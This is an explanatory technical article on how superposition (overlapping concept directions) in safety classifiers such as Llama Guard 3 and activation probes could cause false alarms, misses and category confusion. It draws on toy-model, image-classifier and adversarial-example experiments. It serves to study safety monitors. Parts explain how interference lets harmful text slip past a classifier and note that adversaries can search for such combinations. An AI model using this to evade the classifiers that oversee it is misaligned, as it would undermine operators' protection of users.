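# Superposition of harm concepts in safety classifiers and its effect on misclassification

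## What safety classifiers do and what overlap inside them would mean

A safety classifier is a system that labels text as harmful or harmless, sometimes adding a category such as hate, fraud or self-harm. Companies that run chatbots use these classifiers to screen what users type and what the chatbot replies. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which turn text into long lists of numbers and compute a verdict from them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small neural networks can store more concepts than their lists have entries by letting the concepts overlap, which is called superposition. Because of the overlap, when one concept is present, others look slightly present too. In a safety classifier, text about one kind of harm might partly register as another kind, or harmless text as harmful.

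Superposition could plausibly explain some of safety classifiers' mistakes, but this explanation is easy to accept too quickly. Harm concepts may overlap simply because they mean similar things, and classifiers make mistakes for many reasons unrelated to overlap.

### From a request to a verdict

Two designs matter most for this question. A guard model is a separate model, usually a fine-tuned language model, that checks prompts or responses against a list of harm categories. An activation probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that engineers train on the activations (internal numbers) of another model.

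Llama Guard 3 is a typical guard model. Meta made it by further training Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model with about eight billion parameters, on conversations with safety labels. Newer guard models exist, but researchers still use Llama Guard 3 as a reference point. For example, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared their own detector with it in *LLM Safety From Within*.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a note threatening a neighbour over her religion. The operator's software inserts this request into a longer prompt for the safety classifier, using the template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. The prompt begins with the task of checking the user's messages for unsafe content, followed by the list of categories, the conversation and the required answer format. The first line of the answer must read "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" a second line must give the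 codes of the violated categories. To check the chatbot's reply instead, the operator changes "User" to "Agent" in the template and includes both the request and the reply.

The 8B version of Llama Guard 3 has 14 categories. Thirteen come from a hazard list by the industry consortium MLCommons, and Meta added the last for chatbots that can run code.

| Code | Category | Examples of what it covers |
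|---|---|---|
| S1 | Violent Crimes | terrorism, murder, assault, violence toward animals |
| S2 | Non-Violent Crimes | threats, fraud, theft, drug crimes, hacking |
| S3 | Sex-Related Crimes | sex trafficking, sexual assault, harassment |
| S4 | Child Sexual Exploitation | sexual abuse of children |
| S5 | Defamation | damaging falsehoods about a living person |
| S6 | Specialized Advice | financial, medical or legal advice |
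| S7 | Privacy | sensitive, nonpublic personal information |
| S8 | Intellectual Property | violations of other people's rights in a work |
| S9 | Indiscriminate Weapons | chemical, biological and nuclear weapons |
| S10 | Hate | demeaning people for their race, religion or disability |
| S11 | Suicide & Self-Harm | suicide, self-injury, disordered eating |
| S12 | Sexual Content | erotica |
| S13 | Elections | false information about how, when or where to vote |
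| S14 | Code Interpreter Abuse | denial-of-service attacks, escapes from a sandbox |

The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. According to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card, the probability at the first token serves as the "unsafe" score. The operator picks a threshold and flags whatever scores above it. The model generates the category codes afterwards. For the threatening note, a sensible second line would be "S2,S10", since threats fall under S2 and attacks on someone's religion under S10.

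Llama Guard 3 produces its harmful-or-harmless score before it writes any category, so it can flag a text correctly and still give it the wrong category code. Other guards score the categories first. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes a model that computes 14 category scores and takes the highest as its overall score, so an inflated score in a single category is enough to flag a harmless text.

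The codes have no fixed meaning. S9 stood for Hate in Meta's *Llama Guard 2* but stands for Indiscriminate Weapons in version 3. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained the first model of the series to follow whatever list of categories the prompt contains. They shuffled the numbering between training examples and left out categories at random. When they left out every category that a text violated, they changed its label to "safe". The right answer therefore depends on the list, and the model has to match the text's content with the category descriptions in the prompt. Llama Guard 4 keeps the same template, with all 14 categories in one list, according to its entry in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*.

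An activation probe computes a score from a language model's activations, without the prompt, the list or the written answer. A language model consists of layers, which are successive steps of computation. Each layer produces a series of numbers, called activations, for every token of the text. Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 of them per token at each layer. The model produces these activations whenever it processes text, whether or not a probe uses them.

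Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out the simplest version, which takes activations from a layer in the middle of the model. The probe has one weight for each activation. For every token it multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, an operation that mathematicians call the dot product. It then averages over the n tokens of the text:

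score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Here w is the list of weights and x₁ to xₙ are the activations for each token. The probe adds a constant, squeezes the result into the range 0 to 1, and flags the text if this score exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until harmful examples tend to score high and harmless ones low.

Probes are attractive because they need much less computation than guard models. A guard model is a second language model that has to run on every message, while a probe adds a few thousand multiplications per token to work the chatbot has already done. Google's researchers used their findings to put probes into Gemini, the company's chatbot model. Anthropic has a similar arrangement for its Claude models, described in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, in which a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to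 a stronger classifier.

A single probe of this kind does not identify the category of harm. The probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), which run on Llama 3.1 8B, the model from which Meta made Llama Guard 3, output only "harmful" or "safe". To distinguish categories, researchers can train a separate probe for each one, such as hate, fraud or self-harm. They can then compare the probes' lists of weights.

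The boundary between the designs is somewhat blurry. Jiao and colleagues call their detector a guard model, but it collects activations from every layer of an unmodified language model and feeds them to a small network. By the definitions above, it is a nonlinear activation probe.

### Concepts as directions

A list of 4,096 numbers also describes an arrow in a space with 4,096 dimensions, where the geometry of two or three dimensions still applies. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. It is large when they point the same way, zero when they are perpendicular and negative when they point in opposite directions. A linear probe therefore measures how far the activations reach along one direction.

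This is useful only if the network stores the concept along a direction, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent single words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen", as if there were a direction for gender. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an input whose activations reach far along directions for "tallness", "peak" and perhaps "Matterhorn" at once.

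Elhage and colleagues write this as a sum. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and each feature has a direction. The activations are then

x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

where d₁ is the direction of the first feature and a₁ is how strongly that feature is present. For the note to the neighbour, one term might stand for "threat", another for "religion", and many more for the language, the tone and the request to write something. A probe for threats takes the dot product of x with the threat direction. If the religion direction is perpendicular to it, the religion term adds nothing to the score. If the two directions overlap, some of the religion term leaks in. This leak is interference, and its size depends on the angle between the directions and on how strongly the other feature is present.

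Guard models are open to the same analysis, because their verdict also ends in a dot product. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, give the usual formula for the last step of a language model. The model takes the dot product of its final activations with a fixed list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and then converts the results into probabilities. If u stands for the list belonging to "unsafe" and s for the list belonging to "safe", it follows that

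log [P(unsafe) / P(safe)] = x·(u − s)

At its last layer, a guard model compares "unsafe" with "safe" by measuring how far its activations extend along the single direction u − s. The main difference from a linear probe is that the many earlier layers can perform far more complicated computations.

Lee and colleagues separate a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which networks represent all features as directions, from a weak version, in which they represent some features that way. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as the circle in which language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version has plenty of support, but it doesn't establish whether networks represent any particular untested concept as a direction.

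Whether a linear probe can detect a concept also depends on how researchers define it. Lee and colleagues cite a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes on its activations were only 62–75% accurate at telling black stones from white ones, but reached 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours". "Harmful" is a far vaguer label than any of these, and its meaning changes with the policy that annotators follow. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature definition and dataset. A direction for hate in Llama 3.1 8B is thus weak evidence about Llama Guard 3, even though Llama Guard 3 is based on that model.

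### Wrong verdicts and their costs

A safety classifier can make three kinds of error. It can flag harmless text (a false alarm), fail to flag harmful text (a miss), or flag harmful text but assign it to the wrong category (category confusion).

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, defines the false-alarm rate as the share of benign items that a classifier flags, and the miss rate as the share of harmful items that it lets through. For a given classifier, lowering the threshold reduces misses and raises false alarms. Where to set it depends on how common harmful text is and on how much each error costs:

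cost per item = (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm + p × miss rate × cost of a miss

with p the share of items that are harmful. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a false-alarm rate of 1% means about ten flagged harmless requests for every harmful one that arrives. A miss would have to cost roughly a thousand times as much as a false alarm before a percentage point of either weighed the same.

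Some developers think missing a harmful request is serious enough to justify many false alarms, at least for certain subjects. Anthropic launched its model Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Ordinary biology questions went to a less capable model, as the company knew they would (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Even after narrowing the classifier, Anthropic kept a safety margin, so the classifier still blocks some requests that are very likely benign. False alarms matter less when a probe's flag only sends an exchange to a second classifier. A mistaken flag then uses some computing time, and the user may never notice.

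Category confusion matters even though the classifier did catch the harmful text, because companies attach different consequences to different categories. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that, for Opus 5.5, a cybersecurity flag sends the request to one older model and a biology flag sends it to another. A flag for distillation, meaning an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning, blocks the request outright. The category also determines whether the customer pays for a request that Anthropic blocked before any output, and which verification programme a legitimate researcher can apply to.

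Misclassification matters more when people may be in danger. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a user who seems to be planning violence may lose their account after human review, and OpenAI notifies the police of imminent and credible threats to others. A user at risk of self-harm sees crisis resources and encouragement to seek help. In an earlier post, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. If a classifier confuses self-harm with planned violence, human reviewers can correct the error, but by then they have read a private conversation that might not otherwise have reached them.

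Confusing one category with another can also cause a classifier to miss a harmful text. Operators of Llama Guard may remove categories from its list to suit their own rules. If the model mistakes a violation of a listed category for a violation of a removed one, its trained response is "safe".

### Three separate claims

The idea that superposition makes safety classifiers err combines three claims. Each can be false even if the ones before it are true.

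1. Harm concepts have overlapping directions. To test this, researchers find a direction for each category and measure the angles between them.
2. The overlap comes from a shortage of dimensions rather than from shared meaning. Sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation have much in common, so one would expect their directions to be similar even in a network with unlimited room. Nor do 14 categories come anywhere near filling 4,096 dimensions. If there is a shortage, it arises because the same space has to hold a great many other concepts as well. Overlap between concepts with unrelated meanings would be better evidence of it.
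3. The overlap causes errors. It might not: the overlapping concepts may rarely occur in the same text, later layers may filter out small leaks, or a leak may be too small to push a score across the threshold. A correlation between overlap and errors would not settle the matter, because categories with similar meanings are likely both to overlap more and to be harder to tell apart for any classifier, however it stores them. The convincing test is to change the overlap while holding other things fixed, and see whether the verdicts change.

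Most of the evidence about internal directions comes from general language models, and much less comes from guard models.

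## How sharing dimensions creates interference between concepts

When a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, some of the concepts' directions must overlap. This overlap causes interference, whose size we can calculate with simple algebra.

### The interference formula

The superposition literature writes the sum of features from the previous section as h = Wf. Here h is the list of activations, f lists how strongly each feature is present, and the columns of the matrix W are the feature directions w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on. To read feature i, a probe takes the dot product of h with wᵢ:

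wᵢ·h = fᵢ|wᵢ|² + Σ fⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)

where the sum runs over every other feature j. The first term is the strength of feature i times the squared length of its direction, so a direction of length 1 returns exactly fᵢ. The sum is the interference. An absent feature has a strength of zero and adds nothing to it.

Suppose the directions for threats and hate have length 1 and a dot product of 0.6. A classifier scores each concept by taking the dot product of the text's activation vector with the concept's direction, and detects the concept when the score exceeds 0.5. A text that contains a threat at strength 1 and no hate scores 0.6 on hate, so the classifier detects hate that isn't there. If the directions' dot product were −0.6, a text containing both concepts at strength 1 would score 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 on each, and the classifier would miss both.

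A probe doesn't have to point along the feature's own direction, though. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the vector that represents a feature from the vector that reads it. Let hate be (1, 0) and threats (0.6, 0.8), which again have a dot product of 0.6. The probe (1, −0.75) returns 1 for hate and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for threats, so it reads hate without interference from threats. But this probe has length 1.25 instead of 1, so it amplifies random noise by a quarter.

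Garg and colleagues prove that features can be read accurately even when all their directions are nearly parallel. Interference depends on the dot product between one concept's probe and the other concept's direction, so a large cosine between two harm directions does not by itself show interference. With 14 categories in thousands of dimensions, a probe for one category can completely cancel interference from the other 13, provided that no category's direction is a linear combination of the others. A probe cannot cancel interference from every other feature once there are more features than dimensions.

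### The toy models

Elhage and colleagues built their toy models to find out when training produces such crowding. The input is a list of invented features. Each is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses this list into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct it, in one of two ways:

linear: f′ = WᵀWf + b

ReLU: f′ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

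The matrix WᵀW contains the dot products of all pairs of feature directions, so each output is the reading from the interference formula plus a constant bias, b. The ReLU function then replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, with more weight on features the researchers designated as important.

With 20 features and five dimensions, the linear network always stored the five most important features and dropped the rest. The ReLU network did the same when features were present most of the time. As features became rarer, it stored more of them by letting their directions overlap. With five features and two dimensions, the ReLU network stored two features at right angles when features were common, four in two opposite pairs at 80% sparsity, and all five as a pentagon at 90%.

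The ReLU removes negative interference. If only one feature is present, the features opposite it get negative readings, which the ReLU sets to zero. A negative bias removes small positive interference as well. For example, a bias of −0.31 reduces a reading of 0.31 to zero. The bias also lowers the correct reading, and training compensates by making the directions slightly longer. A classifier's threshold has a similar effect because weak readings don't trigger it.

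Errors remain when several features are present at once. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension with directions 1 and −1, so the single activation is h = f₁ − f₂. A positive value indicates feature 1 and a negative value indicates feature 2. If both are present at full strength, they cancel, and the network gives the same output as when neither is present. When each feature independently occurs in 1% of inputs, this happens in one input in 10,000. A network that stored only one of the two features would get the other wrong in one input in 100.

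This encoding depends on the ReLU. Shi and colleagues show that a linear decoder recovers at most half the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore perform poorly on a feature that the network stores and a nonlinear decoder could read almost perfectly.

### Five harm concepts in two dimensions

The pentagon shows how interference could produce wrong categories. Suppose five harm concepts have directions of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of cos 72° = 0.31, and all other pairs have cos 144° = −0.81. The classifier projects its activations onto each direction and detects any concept whose value is above 0.5.

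| Concepts present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.19 | 1 |

The classifier is correct when one concept is present alone or with a neighbour, but it gets the other five of the ten possible pairs wrong. For example, when concepts 2 and 5 are both present, each scores 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and the classifier misses them. Concept 1, which is absent but lies between them, receives 0.31 from each and scores 0.62.

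The classifier flags the harmful text, but under the wrong category. The same arithmetic produces other errors if some of the concepts are harmless. If concepts 2 and 5 are harmless and concept 1 is a harm, the classifier raises a false alarm. If concepts 2 and 5 are harms and concept 1 is harmless, it misses the harmful text.

Moving the threshold doesn't help, because the absent concept has a higher reading than the two that are present. A more sophisticated decoder might not help either. The directions of concepts 2 and 5 add up to 0.62 times the direction of concept 1, so a text containing both concepts at full strength produces the same activations as a text containing only concept 1 at strength 0.62. A decoder could tell the two texts apart only if concepts always occurred at full strength and it were designed to use that fact.

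Elhage and colleagues found that a network arranged five features as a regular pentagon when each was present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others. Only about 2% of such inputs contain two or more of the features. Harm concepts are not independent. Threats often occur with hate, as in the note to the neighbour, and this overlap changes how a network arranges the two concepts.

### Concepts that occur together

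Elhage and colleagues also trained toy models on features that always occurred together and on features that never did. When a model had two dimensions for two pairs of features that always occurred together, it learned to place the features in each pair at right angles, so they didn't interfere with each other. With three pairs, two dimensions were too few for this, and the features in each pair ended up side by side. Features that never occurred together ended up pointing in opposite directions.

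When the researchers made the features more common, features that tended to occur together merged. The network kept one direction for their sum and lost the difference between them. A safety classifier with two merged categories could still detect that one of them was present, but not tell which one.

In these toy models, training puts the most damaging interference between features that rarely occur together. If guard models behave similarly, unusual combinations of harms should cause more errors than common ones. Two harms that never appeared together in training could have opposite directions and cancel when a text contains both.

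Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, repeated the exercise with realistic correlations. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia text, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions, and represented each passage as a list of zeros and ones showing which of these words appeared. They trained the same kind of ReLU network to compress and reconstruct the lists. This network is far simpler than a language model, but its features are known exactly.

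Interference often made the readings more accurate. "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur in the same passages, and their directions overlapped so that the presence of "December" raised the reading for "Christmas". The word "Christmas" alone produced a reading of only about 0.2, but in 81% of the test passages containing it, the surrounding words brought the reading closer to the correct value of 1. A negative bias suppressed the reading for "Christmas" when "December" appeared without it.

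A network that relies on context in this way gives weaker readings when a feature appears in an unfamiliar context. Prieto and colleagues found this for "Christmas" in unusual passages. A safety classifier might similarly miss a harm concept that appears without the concepts that usually accompany it. Such misses would be a drawback of sharing dimensions, even though the interference is useful on most texts.

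The experiment also shows that overlap can come from shared meaning and a shortage of dimensions at the same time. With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clear clusters, such as sports terms and proper names, because the shortage made the network rely more on the relations between words. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions. Adding dimensions helps to separate the two causes, since overlap that disappears in a wider network was at least partly due to the shortage. The test is imperfect because the clusters reappeared at 800 dimensions when the researchers added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

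Directions can also be arranged meaningfully when dimensions are not scarce. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to give the compass direction from one US city to another. It learned two coordinates for each city, which together formed a map. When they kept only these coordinates and blanked out the rest of the activations, accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%. Nearby cities had similar coordinates because of their locations, not because the network lacked dimensions. Harm categories might likewise overlap because they all score high on some common quantity, such as severity.

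### What counts as superposition

Prieto and colleagues define a set of features as being in superposition when each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other's and a single decoder can recover every feature's value to a stated accuracy. They measure accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for always guessing the average. If a linear decoder is accurate enough, they call the superposition linear. The twelve months were in linear superposition in their word network, since a linear decoder reached an R² of 0.98 although no two months had perpendicular directions.

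Fourteen overlapping harm categories in a network with thousands of dimensions could meet both conditions without showing that the network stores more features than it has dimensions. Shi and colleagues therefore add a ratio, the number of recoverable features divided by the number of dimensions. This ratio must exceed 1 before one can say that the network has used overlap to gain capacity.

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, are easy to confuse with superposition but can occur without it. A neuron here is one entry in the list of activations. Suppose a network has two neurons and stores "weapon" along the first and "medicine" along the second. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), makes each neuron respond to both concepts, so both neurons are polysemantic. But the dot product of the two directions is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so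 a probe along either direction still measures its own concept without interference from the other. Finding a neuron that responds to both weapons and medicine would therefore not show that a classifier is prone to confuse them.

Shi and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons to represent each feature separately, when random starting weights happen to assign several features to one neuron. Experiments are needed to determine whether neurons in real language models mix harm concepts.

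### How much overlap and how much width

Mathematicians have known since the 1970s how far apart a set of directions can be. For N directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with N larger than m, at least one pair must have an overlap of

√[(N − m) / (m(N − 1))]

or more, ignoring signs. This is the Welch bound. For five directions in a plane it gives 0.61, and the largest overlap in the pentagon, 0.81, is above it.

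According to Shi and colleagues, the squared overlaps must also add up to at least N(N − m)/m, counting each pair twice. For five directions in a plane, this minimum is 7.5, and the pentagon meets it exactly. Rearranging the directions can shift overlap from some pairs to others, but it can't bring the total below 7.5.

Whether this overlap matters depends on the decoder and on k, the number of features present at once. A linear decoder takes one dot product per feature. A sparse decoder instead looks for the smallest total of feature strengths that reproduces the activations, which favours explanations with few features. The width that each one needs grows at a different rate:

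| Decoder | What it must read correctly | Width grows roughly as |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | every combination of k features | k² log N |
| Linear | a typical combination of k features | k log N |
| Sparse | every combination of k features | k log(N/k) |

Garg and colleagues proved the result in the first row, along with a lower bound that nearly matches it. The lower bound also holds for probes that answer yes or no by comparing a dot product with a threshold, even with an added bias and ReLU. The sparse result comes from compressed sensing, an older field concerned with recovering signals from few measurements.

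The middle row comes from *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026), which assumes random directions and requires success with high probability instead of always. This requirement is much weaker because most of the interference cancels in a typical combination, whereas in the worst one it all has the same sign. Assuming a typical combination may be too optimistic when someone is trying to get harmful text past a classifier, since they have a reason to search for bad combinations.

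The two main designs of safety classifier also differ in their decoders. A linear activation probe computes only one dot product. A guard model has many nonlinear layers before its final comparison, and Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the networks behind language models, can carry out sparse decoding step by step. A guard model could therefore in principle remove interference that a linear probe cannot, though the proof doesn't show that training leads any guard model to do so.

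### Counting the features

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 4,096 dimensions for the 8B model, and fine-tuning it into a guard model would not normally change that number. This is more than enough for fourteen harm categories, so any need to share dimensions has to come from thousands of finer features, such as particular drugs, weapons, slurs, languages and tones of voice.

Nobody knows how many features a model has. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives an idea of the scale researchers work with. It describes a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its dictionary had 2.1 million directions, and it used 64 of them for each token. Both numbers were training settings, so they do not measure how many features the model has. The activations came from the base version of GPT-4o,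 a general language model rather than a guard model.

If a network scattered millions of directions at random, any two would be nearly perpendicular. In m dimensions, their squared cosine averages 1/m, so the typical cosine in 4,096 dimensions is 1/64, or about 0.016. Careful placement would hardly lower the average squared cosine, because its minimum is also close to 1/m when there are many more directions than dimensions.

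Interference from many tiny overlaps adds up. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) approximate the variance of the interference as the product of the number of other active features, their mean squared strength, and the mean squared overlap. With 100 other features active at strength 1, the standard deviation is √(100/4096), or about 0.16. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller classifier with an assumed width of 768. Its last column is based on a normal distribution for the interference, as in Guo and colleagues' paper.

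| Width | Typical cosine | Other active features | Standard deviation of interference | Chance that an absent concept reads above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 64 | 0.13 | 0.003% |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 100 | 0.16 | 0.07% |
| 768 | 0.036 | 64 | 0.29 | 4% |
| 768 | 0.036 | 100 | 0.36 | 8% |

At a width of 4,096, random interference would rarely push a clear-cut case across the threshold, though it could decide close cases. At a width of 768, with 100 other active features and 14 harm concepts to check, about 70% of harmless texts would trigger at least one harm concept if the errors were independent. A classifier with that error rate would be useless, so a working classifier of this width must either have fewer active features or have harm concepts that overlap less with other features than they would if placed at random.

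Vompa's deliberately cautious guarantee gives similar orders of magnitude. If 64 features are active and readings must be within 0.5 of the truth with 99% probability, reading all 2.1 million features takes about 10,000 dimensions. By the same inequality, reading only 14 concepts takes about 4,100. The construction that Garg and colleagues use to cover every possible combination would need roughly a million dimensions.

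Interference in real networks can be lower or higher than random placement predicts. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues gave important features more room, and training a guard model makes harm concepts important, which should reduce interference below the figures in the table. But the features in a real text are related to each other. If many of them overlap slightly with the same harm direction, and with the same sign, their contributions add up instead of cancelling. A hundred features that each overlap by only 0.016 would raise the reading by 1.6, which is more than the harm concept contributes at full strength.

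A narrow network may also fail to store some features at all. Guo and colleagues trained toy models with 10,000 features, of which about 50 were active at a time. Below a critical width, the network stored some features well and barely represented others. When features differed in frequency, the rarer ones were more likely to be left out. The critical width grows as k log(N/k), where N is the number of features and k is the number active at once. For 2.1 million features, this expression is about 670 with 64 active and about 1,000 with 100 active. The constant of proportionality is unknown, so these values only suggest that 768 dimensions could be near the limit and that 4,096 are probably above it. A classifier that never stored a rare harm concept would miss it even in a text where no other concept interfered.

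## Controlled experiments linking overlap to wrong labels

The calculations above show how overlap could cause errors. To test whether it does, researchers have trained networks in which they control the overlap, and counted the mistakes. These were toy networks, image classifiers and general language models, not safety classifiers, and the concepts were things like trucks, colours and simple commands.

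Most of the experiments used adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that the network mislabels them, although a person would still label them correctly. Ordinary accuracy is the share of unchanged inputs that the network labels correctly, and worst-case accuracy is the share it labels correctly after researchers make the most damaging small change they can find to each input.

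### Classes squeezed through a bottleneck

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) invented a task in which the right label is always known. Each input is a list of numbers grouped by class, and the right label is the class whose numbers have the largest sum. The network compresses the list into a few dimensions, then scores each class by taking a dot product with that class's direction. The researchers controlled the overlap by choosing how many classes and dimensions to use. The networks were more than 95% accurate on ordinary inputs. After changing an input, the researchers recalculated its right label and counted an error only if the network's answer didn't match it.

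Worst-case accuracy fell steeply as they put more classes into the same number of dimensions:

| Dimensions | One class per dimension | Two classes per dimension | Three classes per dimension | Four classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

With one dimension per class, the network learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts to find a damaging change all failed. Worst-case accuracy in this setting was still below 100%, possibly because it also counts inputs that the network got wrong before any change. Having more classes, which could make the task harder even without overlap, doesn't explain the results. Ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2% worst-case accuracy, while eight classes in two dimensions gave 11.1%.

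The class directions also predict how evidence for one class affects the choice between two others. To move the activations from class j to class k as efficiently as possible, a change has to follow the difference between their directions, wₖ − wⱼ. The score of any third class l then changes in proportion to

wₗ·(wₖ − wⱼ)

Suppose hate has the direction (1, 0) and threats (0, 1). If fraud has the direction (0.71, 0.71), the formula gives −0.71 + 0.71 = 0, so signs of fraud in the text don't affect the choice between hate and threats. If its direction is (0.71, −0.71), the formula gives −1.41, so any sign of fraud favours hate over threats, even if fraud is irrelevant to that choice. Both arrangements have three classes in two dimensions, so the number of dimensions alone doesn't determine which categories a classifier will confuse.

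Stevinson and colleagues searched for the most damaging input changes and found that they closely matched the ones they had calculated from the class directions. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about zero for random changes. When the researchers kept one class's direction perpendicular to all the others, damaging changes between the other classes did not alter that class's inputs.

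The same geometry explains why a change that makes one network misclassify an input often does the same to another. Rotating all the directions together leaves their dot products unchanged, so two networks that differ only by a rotation have the same weaknesses. Whether separately trained networks learn the same arrangement depends on their training data. The researchers trained ten networks on each of three kinds of data and tested all 45 pairs within each kind. Only 5% of damaging changes carried over from one network to the other when the inputs were independent, and 33% did when inputs occurred in linked pairs. When each class tended to occur with its neighbours in a fixed ring, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% carried over.

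If safety classifiers behave similarly, two trained on similar data would tend to misclassify the same texts. The second would then catch fewer of the first one's errors than its own accuracy suggests.

### The same bottleneck in an image classifier

Stevinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with a vision transformer, an image network built much like a language model. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes such as trucks, cats and dogs, and inserted a bottleneck just before the class scores. The table gives the mean overlap, the average absolute cosine between class directions. The worst-case changes altered each colour value by less than 1% of its range.

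| Dimensions for ten classes | Mean overlap | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on blurred or noisy photos | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

The class directions again predicted side effects. A small change that made the network mistake a truck for a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The correlation between predicted and actual effects on the classes not involved in the mistake was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten.

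Worst-case accuracy was low even with ten dimensions, when the class directions hardly overlapped. Overlap between them therefore can't be the main reason this network is so easy to fool, though overlap in earlier layers might contribute. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary.

The vision transformer's ordinary accuracy fell from 89% to 58% as the bottleneck narrowed, but most of this loss probably came from something other than overlap, such as the difficulty of training the model through a narrow bottleneck. In ResNet-50, an image network of a different design, mean overlap rose just as much, from 0.12 to 0.60, but ordinary accuracy fell only from 97.2% to 94.5%. On a similar task with 100 classes, overlap rose from 0.05 to 0.16 and accuracy stayed at 83%.

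Ten classes can fit into two dimensions because the network only has to give the correct class the highest reading. Ten directions spaced evenly around a circle have a mean overlap of 0.61, about what the researchers measured. If a photo shows a truck at full strength, the "truck" direction gives a reading of 1 and its two neighbours each give cos 36° = 0.81, so the network correctly picks "truck". This works because each photo has exactly one correct label. A text can be both a threat and an instance of hate, so picking only the highest reading would miss a label. A classifier that instead compared each reading with a threshold of 0.5 would flag a full-strength category's two neighbours as well. ResNet-50's good results are therefore weak evidence that overlapping harm categories are harmless.

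Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, ended up with similar directions. This arrangement recurred when the researchers retrained the vision transformer from different random starting weights. They suspect that it reflects which classes the network confuses, in which case the confusion comes first and shapes the overlap. To check, they used a vision transformer that other researchers had already trained on millions of photos and that could distinguish the ten classes almost perfectly. After they trained it with the same kind of bottleneck, the class directions were about equally spaced, and their order differed from run to run.

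A network can also end up using only a few of its dimensions without a deliberate bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues trained the vision transformer at its full width of 384 dimensions with increasing weight decay, the penalty on large weights. The number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in its activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Similarly, a guard model with 4,096 dimensions may use far fewer of them to separate its categories.

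### Varying overlap through sparsity

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, controlled overlap by changing the data instead of the network's width. They trained 30 copies of the ReLU toy network of Elhage and colleagues, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They increased the overlap by making features rarer, from always present to present in one input in ten. They then measured how much changing an input by a tenth of the average input's length could increase the reconstruction error.

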